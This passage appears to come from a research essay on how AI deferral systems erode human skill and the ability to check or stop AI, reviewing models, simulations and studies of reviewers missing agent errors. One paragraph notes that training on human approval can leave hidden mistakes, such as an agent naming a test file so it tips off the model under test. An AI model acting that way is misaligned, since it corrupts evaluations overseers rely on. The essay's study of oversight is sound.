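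Some models also make recovery difficult because of the equation they use for learning. In Huang and Vishnoi's first equation, the factor s(1 − s) makes learning very slow for a person with almost no skill, even one who stops using AI. In Frigerio and colleagues' equation, people who go back to working alone improve fastest when they have the most skill to regain. The predicted difficulty of recovery therefore depends partly on which equation is used, and an experiment on relearning could show which is more accurate.

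### AI failures as practice

People get to practise when an AI sometimes fails. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) model a person who sometimes has access to AI and must otherwise do the task alone. They find that the person should use the AI whenever possible for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the person loses skill and how often the AI is available.

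Relying on an AI can raise or lower average performance, depending on how often the AI is available. Suppose a person scores 80 when in practice and 60 when out of practice, and the AI scores 90. If the AI is available 90% of the time, relying on it gives an average of 87, compared with 80 for always working alone. If it is available only 60% of the time, the average falls to 78. Frequent outages would also give the person practice and keep their score above 60, so the real difference would be smaller. In a deferral system, the AI is "unavailable" on the cases it is unsure about rather than at random, so a loss of skill matters most if it affects those cases.

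Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, treat AI failures as a benefit. Like Huang and Vishnoi's model, theirs links skill and delegation, but it also includes social pressure to use AI. In simulations with an AI capability of 0.9 out of 1, people's skill settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. They also report a threshold at an AI capability of about 0.85. Skill stays above 0.80 while capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.16 when capability reaches 0.90. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 had reached the threshold by March 2023, so today's models would be far past it.

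These figures have weak support. For four fields, including aviation and colonoscopy, Park and colleagues chose the rate of forgetting to make the model reproduce a single observed decline. One adjustable number can always match one observation, so the match does not test the model. They also treated the 38% of pilots who failed a navigation task as a 38% loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all pilots would once have passed. For colonoscopy, they attributed the whole fall in the Polish clinics to AI.

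Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The model fits closely, but many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same two decades. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, come closer to deferral, because in their model a firm and not the worker decides how much of the work goes through the worker. They call this share engagement. The worker also does the task alone whenever the AI fails. The engagement needed to keep a worker's skill from falling is

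g / (f·π + g)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, f is the rate of learning and g is the rate of erosion. With the rates in their numerical example, 0.5 for learning and 0.3 for erosion, a firm whose AI fails 45% of the time must send 57% of the work through the worker to maintain the worker's skill. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the share rises to 92%.

In the version of the model where workers cannot change employer, a firm that follows its own interest would do the opposite and engage workers less as AI becomes more reliable, because a fallback is then less valuable. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, similarly find that a decision-maker who fully foresees the loss of skill may still choose it to get higher output now. A decline in the fallback's skill therefore does not prove that an organisation failed to think ahead.

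Singh and colleagues' model assumes, though, that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill whatever the firm does. It therefore leaves out the case that matters most for deferral, in which a radiologist starts above the break-even accuracy and falls below it.

Singh and colleagues also assume that people learn most from an AI that fails fairly often but not constantly. Researchers at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business see the middle range of reliability as the most dangerous. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor describe a working paper with James Siderius in which a worker decides whether to check an AI's output. A predictably bad AI keeps workers alert, and inattention does little harm when the AI is perfect. When the AI is usually right, workers are tempted to pass on its output unchecked, and over time they lose the skill to check it. Improving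 such an AI can lower a firm's profits, because the firm has to pay workers more to stay vigilant. Making lost skills easier to relearn can also backfire, since workers may become less careful if they think they can catch up later.

The two conclusions are compatible because the models assume different kinds of failure. In Singh and colleagues' model, everyone knows when the AI has failed, and the worker has to take over. In the Dartmouth model, an error looks like any other output, and the worker finds it only by checking. A deferred case is like a failure that everyone knows about, so a moderately reliable deferral system could keep people in better practice than an adviser that is right equally often. But the deferral system's mistakes on the cases it handles itself remain hidden, so people get no practice from them.

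### When the AI learns from the people it has influenced

The models so far mostly cover how people adapt to the AI. In practice, developers often retrain an AI on recent human decisions, so a decline in people's skill could make the AI worse too.

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) consider a company that repeatedly releases an AI adviser, collects the decisions people make with its help, and trains the next version on those decisions. They assume each new version learns to copy the human decisions perfectly. Successive versions therefore get better if people improve on the AI's suggestions, until there is nothing left to improve, and get worse if people make the suggestions worse.

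Suppose the first AI is right 90% of the time, but the people who use it are right only 88% of the time. The next AI learns from their decisions and is also right 88% of the time. If its users again lower accuracy by two points, the third AI will be right 86% of the time. The company may not notice, because it judges each version by how well that version matches human decisions, and every version matches them perfectly. Only an independent check of the right answer, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, would reveal the decline.

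Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to AI suggestions of varying quality. They asked 1,408 people to solve ten knapsack problems each, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The best solution is known, so the researchers could score every answer. People improved on the AI's suggestion at many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted something worse, even though comparing the two totals was fairly easy. Paying them for good results made no difference. From these answers, Sühr and colleagues estimated that if the AI were repeatedly retrained, solutions would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. Ten problems are too few for anyone to lose a skill, so the estimate assumes that people respond the same way to every version of the AI.

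In a deferral system, retraining could also mask deskilling in the break-even test. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the person was initially right on 85% of the deferred cases, and the AI would have been right on 70%. Suppose the person declines to 75%, and the developer then retrains the AI on those answers until it copies them perfectly. The AI would now also be right on 75%, so deferring neither helps nor harms, although joint accuracy has fallen from 94.6% to 92.6%. If the developer had retrained the AI before the decline, it would have learned to be right on 85% of those cases. Human skill is therefore useful for training the AI as well as for handling the cases it defers, at least when the AI can learn the person's judgements from the same inputs.

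*The AI Skill Trap* argues that people have too little reason to protect this value. A worker who uses AI benefits at once, while the decline in data quality is gradual and affects everyone. When an AI defers to humans, the hospital or company using it usually sets the coverage. But that organization may have the same problem if it buys its AI from a developer that trains on data from many customers.

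### How far the models apply to deferral

The two opposite end states in Huang and Vishnoi's model depend on people choosing to delegate more when the AI outperforms them. In deferral, a machine decides which cases people receive. If it follows a fixed rule and the mix of cases stays the same, a radiologist who gets worse still receives the same scans. Her skill may fall, but in the model it settles at a single level, given in the earlier table, instead of spiraling down to zero. The spiral can return if the rule sends her fewer cases as her accuracy falls. It can also return, more slowly, if managers raise the coverage every few years because the AI has improved and the staff have not.

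The models also say nothing about which cases go to the AI. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people delegate tasks at random, so every task a person keeps is worth the same as practice. One can adjust the formula for deferral by multiplying the learning term by w, the value of a deferred case as practice compared with an average one. Final skill is then

s = w(1 − p) / (w(1 − p) + D·p)

With 80% coverage and D at 2, a person's skill settles at 0.11 if deferred cases teach as much as average ones, 0.33 if they teach four times as much, and 0.06 if they teach half as much. The disagreement over difficult and routine cases could therefore matter about as much as a large change in coverage. If deferred cases teach only as much as average ones, the organisation would have to cut coverage from 80% to 50% for skill to settle at 0.33.

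None of these results establishes how long the changes take. Huang and Vishnoi measure time in arbitrary units, so the same curve could cover six months or a whole career. They explain how to estimate D and the other quantities from records of people's work, but their only worked example uses invented data. Measured rates of skill loss don't provide the timescale either, because they come mostly from people who stopped practising altogether.

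The individual parts of the models have better support than the combined result. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, David Krakauer presents another model with a skilled and a dependent state. He rates the evidence that unused skills decay as strong, but the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) present a model that can produce a smooth decline, a sudden collapse or repeated ups and downs, depending on its parameters. They state that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a hypothesis.

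The Norwegian colonoscopy study gives a little evidence against irreversibility, since doctors who stopped using AI performed about as well as they had before. But those doctors had used it for a limited period on a schedule the researchers set, so they had little chance to become dependent in the way the models describe. Krakauer proposes a better test, in which researchers make a tool more available and then less available to the same people. If dependence sustains itself, people's skill should stay low until the tool is much scarcer than it was when their skill began to fall.

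## Deferral rules that follow a changing human

Premise 4 of the argument against deferral, that the system neither detects the loss of skill nor corrects for it, is false if the system tracks the person's reliability and defers less as it falls. For joint accuracy, this reply works in principle. A rule based on the person's true current accuracy on each case would never do worse than the AI alone, because it would stop handing over any case on which the person had fallen below the break-even point. In 2026 several groups published rules that try to do this, but they designed them mainly for people who get tired, and skill loss behaves differently.

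### FALCON counts the person's cases

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, from April 2026, describes a method called FALCON. An ordinary deferral rule depends only on the case, while FALCON also uses the person's workload, meaning the number of cases they have received since the session began. This count rises only when the person gets a case, so each decision affects the later ones. It can therefore make sense for the AI to keep a case that the person would handle slightly better, so that the person is fresher for a case where the AI is much weaker.

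FALCON's developers trained it on simulated people whose accuracy follows a curve in two parts. With n for the workload, the person first warms up:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n₁)², until n reaches n₁

and then tires:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Here n₁ is the workload at which the warm-up ends, n₂ is the workload at which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, the person's accuracy starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after ten cases. It then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100, and levels off at 70%.

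The method learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final answer. The organisation also sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's workload. For coverage of about 40%, for example, the developers required the system to defer 55% to 65% of cases, and a penalty grew during training whenever it went outside those limits. They used the lower limit only to hit a target coverage, but it could also guarantee the person a minimum of practice.

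The developers compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Their main score is roughly the accuracy averaged over every way of dividing the decisions, from the human making them all to the AI making them all. On photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best earlier method 71.0. On the other three sets, which included slides of colon tissue, it led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. When every method was trained for the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead grew with fatigue, from 0.8 points when the simulated person hardly tired to 3.8 under normal fatigue and 5.0 under rapid fatigue.

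Dividing the work between human and AI was better than giving it all to either one when the person tired, but not when the person hardly tired. Under fatigue, withholding some cases from a person makes them more accurate on the cases they still get. Premises 2 and 3, which concern practice, imply the opposite effect.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people, whose mistakes are random and equally likely on every image. For one test, the developers used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, but applied it to the colon slides.

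FALCON receives no feedback on whether the person's answers were right. It receives the image and the workload, and it predicts fatigue from the workload. Its developers trained it on people with a range of starting accuracies, so it works reasonably well with someone new. But a radiologist who has become ten points less accurate over two years would get the same cases as before, because her workload still starts at zero each morning.

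### Learning from the person's recent answers

Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer, the method Mou and colleagues propose, does use the person's answers. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. At each step, the network receives the new case and a record of whether the person's last checked answer was right. It then produces a score for deferring, and the system defers if that score is at least as high as the AI's highest label score.

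For the main test, Mou and colleagues took the accuracy curves of three real people who had each labelled 200 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They chose these three, out of 2,571 annotators, because the accuracy of each changed a lot during the session. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a temporary lapse, and annotator 54 declined late and partly recovered. The test then used a simulated expert whose accuracy followed each curve over a shortened session of 50 steps.

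| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Has a separate setting for each of the 50 steps | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback on the person's answers | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network raised joint accuracy by 3.3 points for annotator 454, but most of that gain did not come from following the person. The network still gained 3.0 points without any feedback, and a rule based only on how far the session had progressed did equally well. Both had learned during training that this annotator gets worse after a certain point, and the annotator did so again at test time. The largest gain came from someone who failed four of the ten attention checks set by the dataset's creators.

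Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

In a second test, the AI read chest X-rays and could defer to a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. The recurrent network raised the score, the same kind used in the Dutch screening study, from 0.792 to 0.836. The timing of the fatigue came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely their drafts matched the final versions. When Mou and colleagues scaled that pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect any deferral decision over the week. So they amplified the changes until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they describe as a stress test. It shows that the method can follow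 large swings in accuracy, but gives little indication of how much a hospital would gain.

The need for amplification points to a general limit on tracking rules, which help only if the person's accuracy crosses the AI's on some cases. If a radiologist's accuracy on the deferred scans drops from far above the AI's to slightly above it, the best rule still defers the same scans, and joint accuracy falls anyway.

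### Experts who change without a known pattern

Dang and colleagues allow experts to come and go and their reliability to change arbitrarily. The system learns while it is in use, and after each case it gets feedback only on the option it chose. If it deferred to an expert, it learns whether that expert was right, but not whether the AI or the other experts would have been.

A system in this position could settle on one option too early, so Dang and colleagues' system sometimes chooses at random. In the version with the most general guarantee, the share of random choices falls from a half at the start to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the system's average loss per case approaches that of the best single deferral strategy chosen in hindsight. They also tested a variant on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Three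 simulated experts each knew two of the categories, and which two they knew gradually changed. The system mostly sent articles to experts who knew the category at the time.

A hospital could not use this method unchanged. The random choices include the AI's possible labels as well as the experts, so the system would occasionally give a patient a random diagnosis. Restricting the random choices to deferrals would avoid this, but the guarantee would then need a new proof. The guarantee also compares the system with the best fixed strategy, which may itself be poor if the experts change a great deal.

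### Hours and years

FALCON resets the workload to zero at the start of every session to roughly approximate a night's sleep. This excludes any decline that sleep does not repair. The longest period Mou and colleagues simulate is a working week.

These methods would be harder to apply over a longer period, because skill loss doesn't repeat the way a working day does. A system can learn from a few hundred afternoons that a person tires after three o'clock, but a radiologist loses her skill once, over several years, so the system would have no earlier declines of hers to learn from. The part of the network that contributed most in the CIFAR-10 test, the learned pattern, would therefore have no data behind it. The system would have to rely on the feedback, which contributed at most 0.36 points in that test.

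Feedback becomes more useful when a person departs from their usual pattern. When Mou and colleagues made annotator 454 fifteen points less accurate for five steps, feedback's contribution rose to 0.58 points. They also tested something closer to a lasting decline, keeping accuracy ten points below its final trained level for ten steps after the normal session ended. The recurrent network remained far better than the rule that ignores time for annotator 454, but it was 1.6 points worse for annotator 54. A network that has learned when someone is usually reliable can therefore perform worse than a simple average once that pattern changes.

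A less elegant option is for an organisation to refit an ordinary deferral rule every year on the latest human answers. This might be enough for slow changes, provided the rule has the right answers to learn from.

### Fatigue and skill loss call for opposite responses

The right response to a drop in a person's accuracy depends on whether the cause is fatigue or lost skill. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy on deferred scans falls by five points. If she is tired from too many cases, the system should send her fewer scans, and she will be better tomorrow. If she is out of practice from too few, the system should send her more. Sending her fewer would make her worse, and the next measurement would seem to justify sending her fewer still.

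A deferral rule that receives only a radiologist's recent accuracy cannot distinguish fatigue from lost skill. The time of day helps separate them, because fatigue should disappear after a good rest. If her accuracy on the first scans of the morning has been falling for a year, and those scans have not become harder, tiredness during the day is unlikely to explain the decline.

FALCON's curve shows the same conflict within a single session. Its simulated people improve over their first few cases and then tire, so someone who gets only two or three cases never reaches their best. A realistic curve over a career would probably also rise and then fall with the number of cases. None of the tracking rules described here accounts for both the harm from too much work and the longer-term harm from too little.

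Outside FALCON, these methods assume that deferral does not affect the person. Mou and colleagues' simulated expert changes with the position in the session, whether or not the system has given them any cases. In one of their tests, on detecting hate speech, the expert improves with "practice" at every step, including steps where the AI took the case. Dang and colleagues treat the experts' changes as fixed in advance. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state openly in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that asking for an expert's answer does not change what the answer would be, "as when a forecast does not affect the weather". This is reasonable for weather models, whose skill does not depend on how often they are consulted. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill, by contrast, handing a task to the AI reduces the person's skill.

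When decisions affect later performance, choosing whoever is best at the moment can be a mistake, even with perfect information. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves a version of this for a system that repeatedly chooses among options that get worse. Always picking the best current option is optimal if the options get worse only with use or only with the passage of time, but it can do badly if one option declines with use and another with time. For example, if one radiologist tires with every scan and another goes home at five, it can be better at four o'clock to use the second, even if she is slightly less accurate, and save the first for the evening. The theorem does not cover skill loss, because skill declines through *lack* of use.

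In *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) study a system that chooses one expert at a time, where only the chosen expert gets feedback and improves. The goal is to do nearly as well as if the system had used the best expert from the beginning. They prove that no selection method can guarantee this without a way to coordinate with the experts. The best expert may learn slowly and make many mistakes early on. The system then chooses that expert less often, so the expert has fewer chances to improve and keeps looking worse than they could have been.

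This describes a trainee's position under a tracking rule quite well. A first-year radiologist is less accurate than the AI on most scans, so a rule that follows her accuracy gives her few of them, and she may never develop the skill the system will need from her in ten years. Singla and colleagues' experts keep what they have learned while they wait, but people who also forget would be harder to plan for. Singla and colleagues' solution is to stop experts from learning on some of the occasions when they are chosen, which makes sense for competing algorithms but hardly for trainees. Tomašev and colleagues instead suggest tracking juniors' skills to give them tasks slightly beyond what they can already do.

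### Fewer deferrals mean less evidence

Usually, only the cases a system defers to a person provide evidence of that person's accuracy, and only if someone later establishes the correct answer. A system that defers less often therefore has less evidence of how accurate the person is.

In the earlier example, the AI deferred 200 of 1,000 cases and the person was right on 85% of them. With 200 checked answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, small enough to distinguish 85% from the break-even accuracy of 70%. If coverage rises until the AI defers only 20 of 1,000 cases, the margin grows to about 16 points, which is too wide to distinguish them. The organisation would then need several thousand cases to find out whether deferring to the person still helped, and the person's skill could change in the meantime.

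Delay also makes the evidence worse, because an old result reflects how reliable the person used to be. Mou and colleagues degraded the feedback on annotator 454 in several ways. The feedback's contribution fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when results arrived only every ten steps, and to 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong. In cancer screening, results can come very late.

Even plentiful results can mislead, because the deferred cases change. An improved AI keeps more of the moderately difficult cases and defers only the most difficult ones. The person's measured accuracy can then fall without any loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly argues that records of how well people check AI output can show a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of cases or general trends.

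Chance can also cause a lasting error. Suppose a person would be right on 80% of a group of cases and the AI on 70%. Over the first 20 deferred cases, the person has about a 9% chance of getting fewer than 14 right, which would make them look worse than the AI. If the system then stops deferring, it gets no more answers that could correct its estimate of the person's accuracy. The person also loses practice on those cases, so an initially wrong estimate may become true.

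Mou and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback, as Dang and colleagues' method does. But Dang and colleagues' schedule does not suit slow skill loss, because it tests the experts most in the early days, when they are still in practice, and least after years of use.

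A system can also infer one person's reliability from another's. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for forecasts in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. Their system learns from past records how the experts' forecasts are correlated, and each time it consults one expert it updates its estimates for the others. How much it learns depends on the correlation; at 0.5, hearing from one expert reduces the uncertainty (variance) about another by a quarter. On three real datasets, the method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives.

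In a hospital, this might reveal a decline shared by all the radiologists, for instance because the same AI had taken over the same scans from all of them. It would be less useful for identifying a radiologist who had lost more skill than her colleagues. It would also need past records of the radiologists' skills declining together, which a hospital introducing its first deferral system would not have.

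A tracking rule could also adjust the person's answers instead of ignoring them. The system in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* learns to correct an expert's predictable errors, such as those of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. If a radiologist who sees only doubtful scans has begun to overestimate the risk of cancer, this correction could make her answers more useful. It could not help with random errors, or with a tumour she no longer recognises. The correction also needs a steady supply of answers. Montreuil and colleagues point out that early mistakes can make the system less likely to consult a useful expert, and that it then stops getting the observations it needs to improve.

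### An upgrade that removes the fallback

All of these difficulties concern how well a system can follow a person. An organisation that solved them completely could still lose its fallback, as an invented example shows.

An AI's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and it is accurate, so the AI is right on 70% of the cases where its confidence is 0.7. The person is right with probability h on every case. The system always knows h exactly and defers whenever the AI's confidence is below it. The person's skill depends on practice. After each period, say a year, h becomes

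0.6 + 0.35d / (d + 0.2)

where d is the share of cases deferred in that period. Someone who gets no cases falls to 0.60, and someone who gets all of them reaches 0.89.

This system settles at h = 0.87. The AI defers the 67.5% of cases where its confidence is below 0.87, which gives the person just enough practice to stay at 0.87. The AI decides the other 32.5% and gets 93.5% of them right, so joint accuracy is 89.1%.

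The developer then improves the AI, so that its confidence is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. It is still accurate, and the deferral rule stays the same.

| Period | Share of cases deferred | Human accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 67.5% | 87% | 89.1% |
| First after the upgrade | 35% | 87% | 91.2% |
| Second | 11% | 82% | 90.1% |
| Third | 0% | 73% | 90.0% |
| Fourth and later | 0% | 60% | 90.0% |

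In the first period, the upgrade clearly succeeds. The person is as good as before and handles only the cases on which the AI is weakest. But 35% of the cases is too little practice to keep h at 0.87, and as h falls, the system defers less. By the third period, the person is less accurate than the AI on every case, so the system stops deferring to them.

The system detected the loss immediately and each time made a choice that maximized joint accuracy for that period. Premise 4 is therefore false here, at least about detecting the loss. Yet the person's accuracy has fallen from 87% to 60%, while joint accuracy is higher than it was before the upgrade. A manager who followed only joint accuracy would see a jump and then a slight decline, and would discover the person's loss of skill when the AI was out of service and the person had to decide every case.

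Going back to the old AI would not undo the damage by itself. Its confidence is never below 0.6, so the system would defer nothing to a person at 0.60, and joint accuracy would be 80% instead of 89.1%. In this example, a little extra practice would start a recovery, because the old system would start deferring cases to the person once they rose above 0.60.

A fixed rule would have preserved more of the person's skill. If the system had kept deferring every case with a confidence below 0.87, it would have continued to defer 35% of cases. The person's accuracy would have settled at 82%, and joint accuracy at 89.6%. The tracking rule therefore gains 0.4 points of joint accuracy but loses the person as a usable fallback.

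The tracking rule is not even the most accurate rule in the long run. If the organisation had kept sending the person 67.5% of cases after the upgrade, the person's accuracy would have stayed at 87% and joint accuracy at 90.2%. That is one point lower than the tracking rule achieves in the first year but slightly higher than it achieves from the second year on. By choosing the best option for each period, the tracking rule erodes a skill that would have been worth keeping despite the lower accuracy in the first year.

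The result depends on the numbers assumed, especially how far a person's accuracy falls without practice. If h never fell below 0.85, the improved AI would always be less confident than that on some cases, and the person would keep receiving at least a quarter of all cases. A doctor whose advantage comes from examining the patient might be in this position. The result also depends on the kind of upgrade. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how rarely it fails or defers. An upgrade that made the AI more accurate only on cases it was already deciding would have raised joint accuracy without taking any practice away from the person.

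A similar separation between the two figures appears in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, whose model has a range in which a person's performance with a tool stays high while their ability without it collapses. In that model the person chooses to rely on the tool more and more, whereas in the upgrade example a rule that is working as designed takes the cases away without any choice by the person.

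## Doing the task, checking it, and stopping the system

The upgrade example describes a person's skill with one number, the chance of deciding a case correctly. That works for a radiologist who reads deferred scans, because she does the same task as the AI. But someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge the agent's work, and someone who can switch a system off has to recognise when to do so. Lack of practice could damage one of these abilities and leave another intact.

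### Three separate abilities

A radiologist may be able to read scans herself but be unable to check the AI's work reliably or tell when to stop it. She may be good at reading the scans the AI defers to her but bad at checking the ones it has already marked, because she has come to trust its marks. She also may not know that the AI has started clearing women who have cancer, because she never sees the scans it clears.

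A headteacher who could not make a timetable for a thousand pupils can still check one by making sure that no teacher is in two rooms at once. But if the software were also sending pupils' records to an outside company, she would not discover this by checking the timetable, so she would not know to stop the system.

A hospital manager who cannot read a mammogram can see that the AI has recalled three times as many women as usual this week and can switch it off, but she cannot tell which of the recalls were wrong.

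When an AI hands single cases to a person, that person must be able to do the task. Someone who approves an AI agent's work needs to be able to check it and, if the agent has gone badly wrong, stop the agent. In a takeover, the person may first have to recognise that the automation has failed and must then do the task. The 747 pilots Casner studied were better at noticing a failed instrument than at diagnosing it.

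### Whether checking is easier than doing

If people can check work they could no longer produce, lost practice matters much less. An organisation could let the AI answer every case and keep people on to check its answers. Programming offers a good precedent, since programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand and now leave that to higher-level languages.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). One praised Claude for any task where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another admitted to losing programming skills but said the skills could come back if needed. A third doubted that programming would return to the way it was before AI, in which case getting rusty would hardly matter.

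Supervisors also gain skills they did not need before. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use software agents. These developers configure the agent before giving it a task, plan the work with it, watch it run and review the result. Someone who had only written code would have to learn much of this.

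How far the argument holds depends on the task. A timetable can be checked against explicit rules. Tomašev and colleagues call this property verifiability, and contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, with open-ended research, which takes expensive human labour to check. Reading a mammogram is more like research. To check an AI's answer of "no cancer", a radiologist has to do the same task, reading the scan and comparing the results. The same is true of most diagnosis and content moderation. Programming lies in between, because anyone can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, but it takes some understanding to know whether the tests cover what matters. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

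Workers' accounts of their own checking give the argument mixed support. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in a wide range of professions. The workers described moving from carrying out tasks to verifying and adapting the AI's answers, so people do supervise AI at work. But they reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. If that confidence in their own ability comes from practice, people who stop practising may also check less. The study did not test this. It measured confidence rather than skill, relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and found correlations, which do not show whether the confidence or the critical thinking came first.

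One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it would have impressed anyone without the experience to see the problem. A senior engineer used AI mainly when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to years of programming without AI. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it.

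These engineers may be right, but nobody tested how many errors they could find. They also answered under their own names, about their employer's product, and those with strong opinions were more likely to volunteer. Many had learned to program before AI could do it for them. So had most of the 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years' experience. Neither study can therefore show whether the new supervisory skills work in someone who has never been able to program without AI.

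### How many errors people find

Experiments with known errors give a more direct answer, and even people who know the task do badly in them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching. Researchers planted errors in the system's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives.

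Suppose a reviewer with those rates checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 44 errors, misses 56 and objects to 90 correct outputs, so about a third of the objections are justified. If the AI improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer catches about 4 of them and still objects to 99 correct outputs, so only about one objection in 24 is justified. A reviewer who gets feedback would reasonably learn to object less, and would then miss more of the remaining errors.

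People who check agents' work have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had a hidden defect. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect and misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people reviewed a record of an agent's steps. They missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

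These results weaken the claim that checking is easy, but they don't show that lost skill makes it hard. The *EduPanel* experts still had their expertise. If skilled people miss more than half of the errors, attention and method may matter more than skill, and a decline in skill might make only a modest difference. A direct test would compare how well people who can do the task and people who cannot find the errors in the same work. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest, because the AI users did worse on a quiz that tested finding errors and reading code.

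The most favourable evidence for the human checker comes from *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. Errors that the human caught made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The human often noticed problems that required scientific judgement or a look at the results, but almost never made the repair. So a person can contribute a good deal by checking while the agents do the work. However, the human detected only 12% to 26% of the specialised agents' errors, and the human's judgement presumably came from scientific training that involved doing such work.

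Checking may also become harder as developers train AI on human judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. If people reward output that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they can see. One mistake that might remain is an agent giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it. If the argument is right, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors in later systems than they do today, even if they keep their skill.

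### Reasons to ask a person who is less accurate

A more radical objection is that once the AI is better at the task, nobody needs the human at all. AI can overtake human experts quickly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, while the best AI's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026.

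Philosophers have a version of this objection for individual judgements. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* calls it AI preemptionism, the view that people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a reliably better AI, because mixing in their own weaker judgement will, on average, make them wrong more often. Lange rejects this view and proposes that people weigh the AI's output together with their own reasons. By default they should still follow a better AI, but not when the question is outside the area where it has proved reliable, when it shows systematic errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something it probably did not consider. This answers part of the objection, but people need some knowledge of the subject to recognise any of these exceptions.

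The objection is right that joint accuracy falls when a system defers to someone who is less accurate than the system on the deferred cases. But organisations also involve people for other reasons, which require different amounts of skill.

One is that humans and AI make different mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 950 right. A person who is right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, answers the same cases. The two will disagree on about 42 of the AI's 50 errors, and also on about 142 cases that the AI got right. If someone then investigates every disagreement and settles it correctly, fewer than 8 errors remain. If the person's accuracy falls to 70%, they expose 35 of the 50 errors, at the cost of 285 unnecessary investigations. The person is less accurate than the AI throughout and still useful, so the break-even accuracy does not apply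 here. (This is double reading and not deferral, because both answer every case.)

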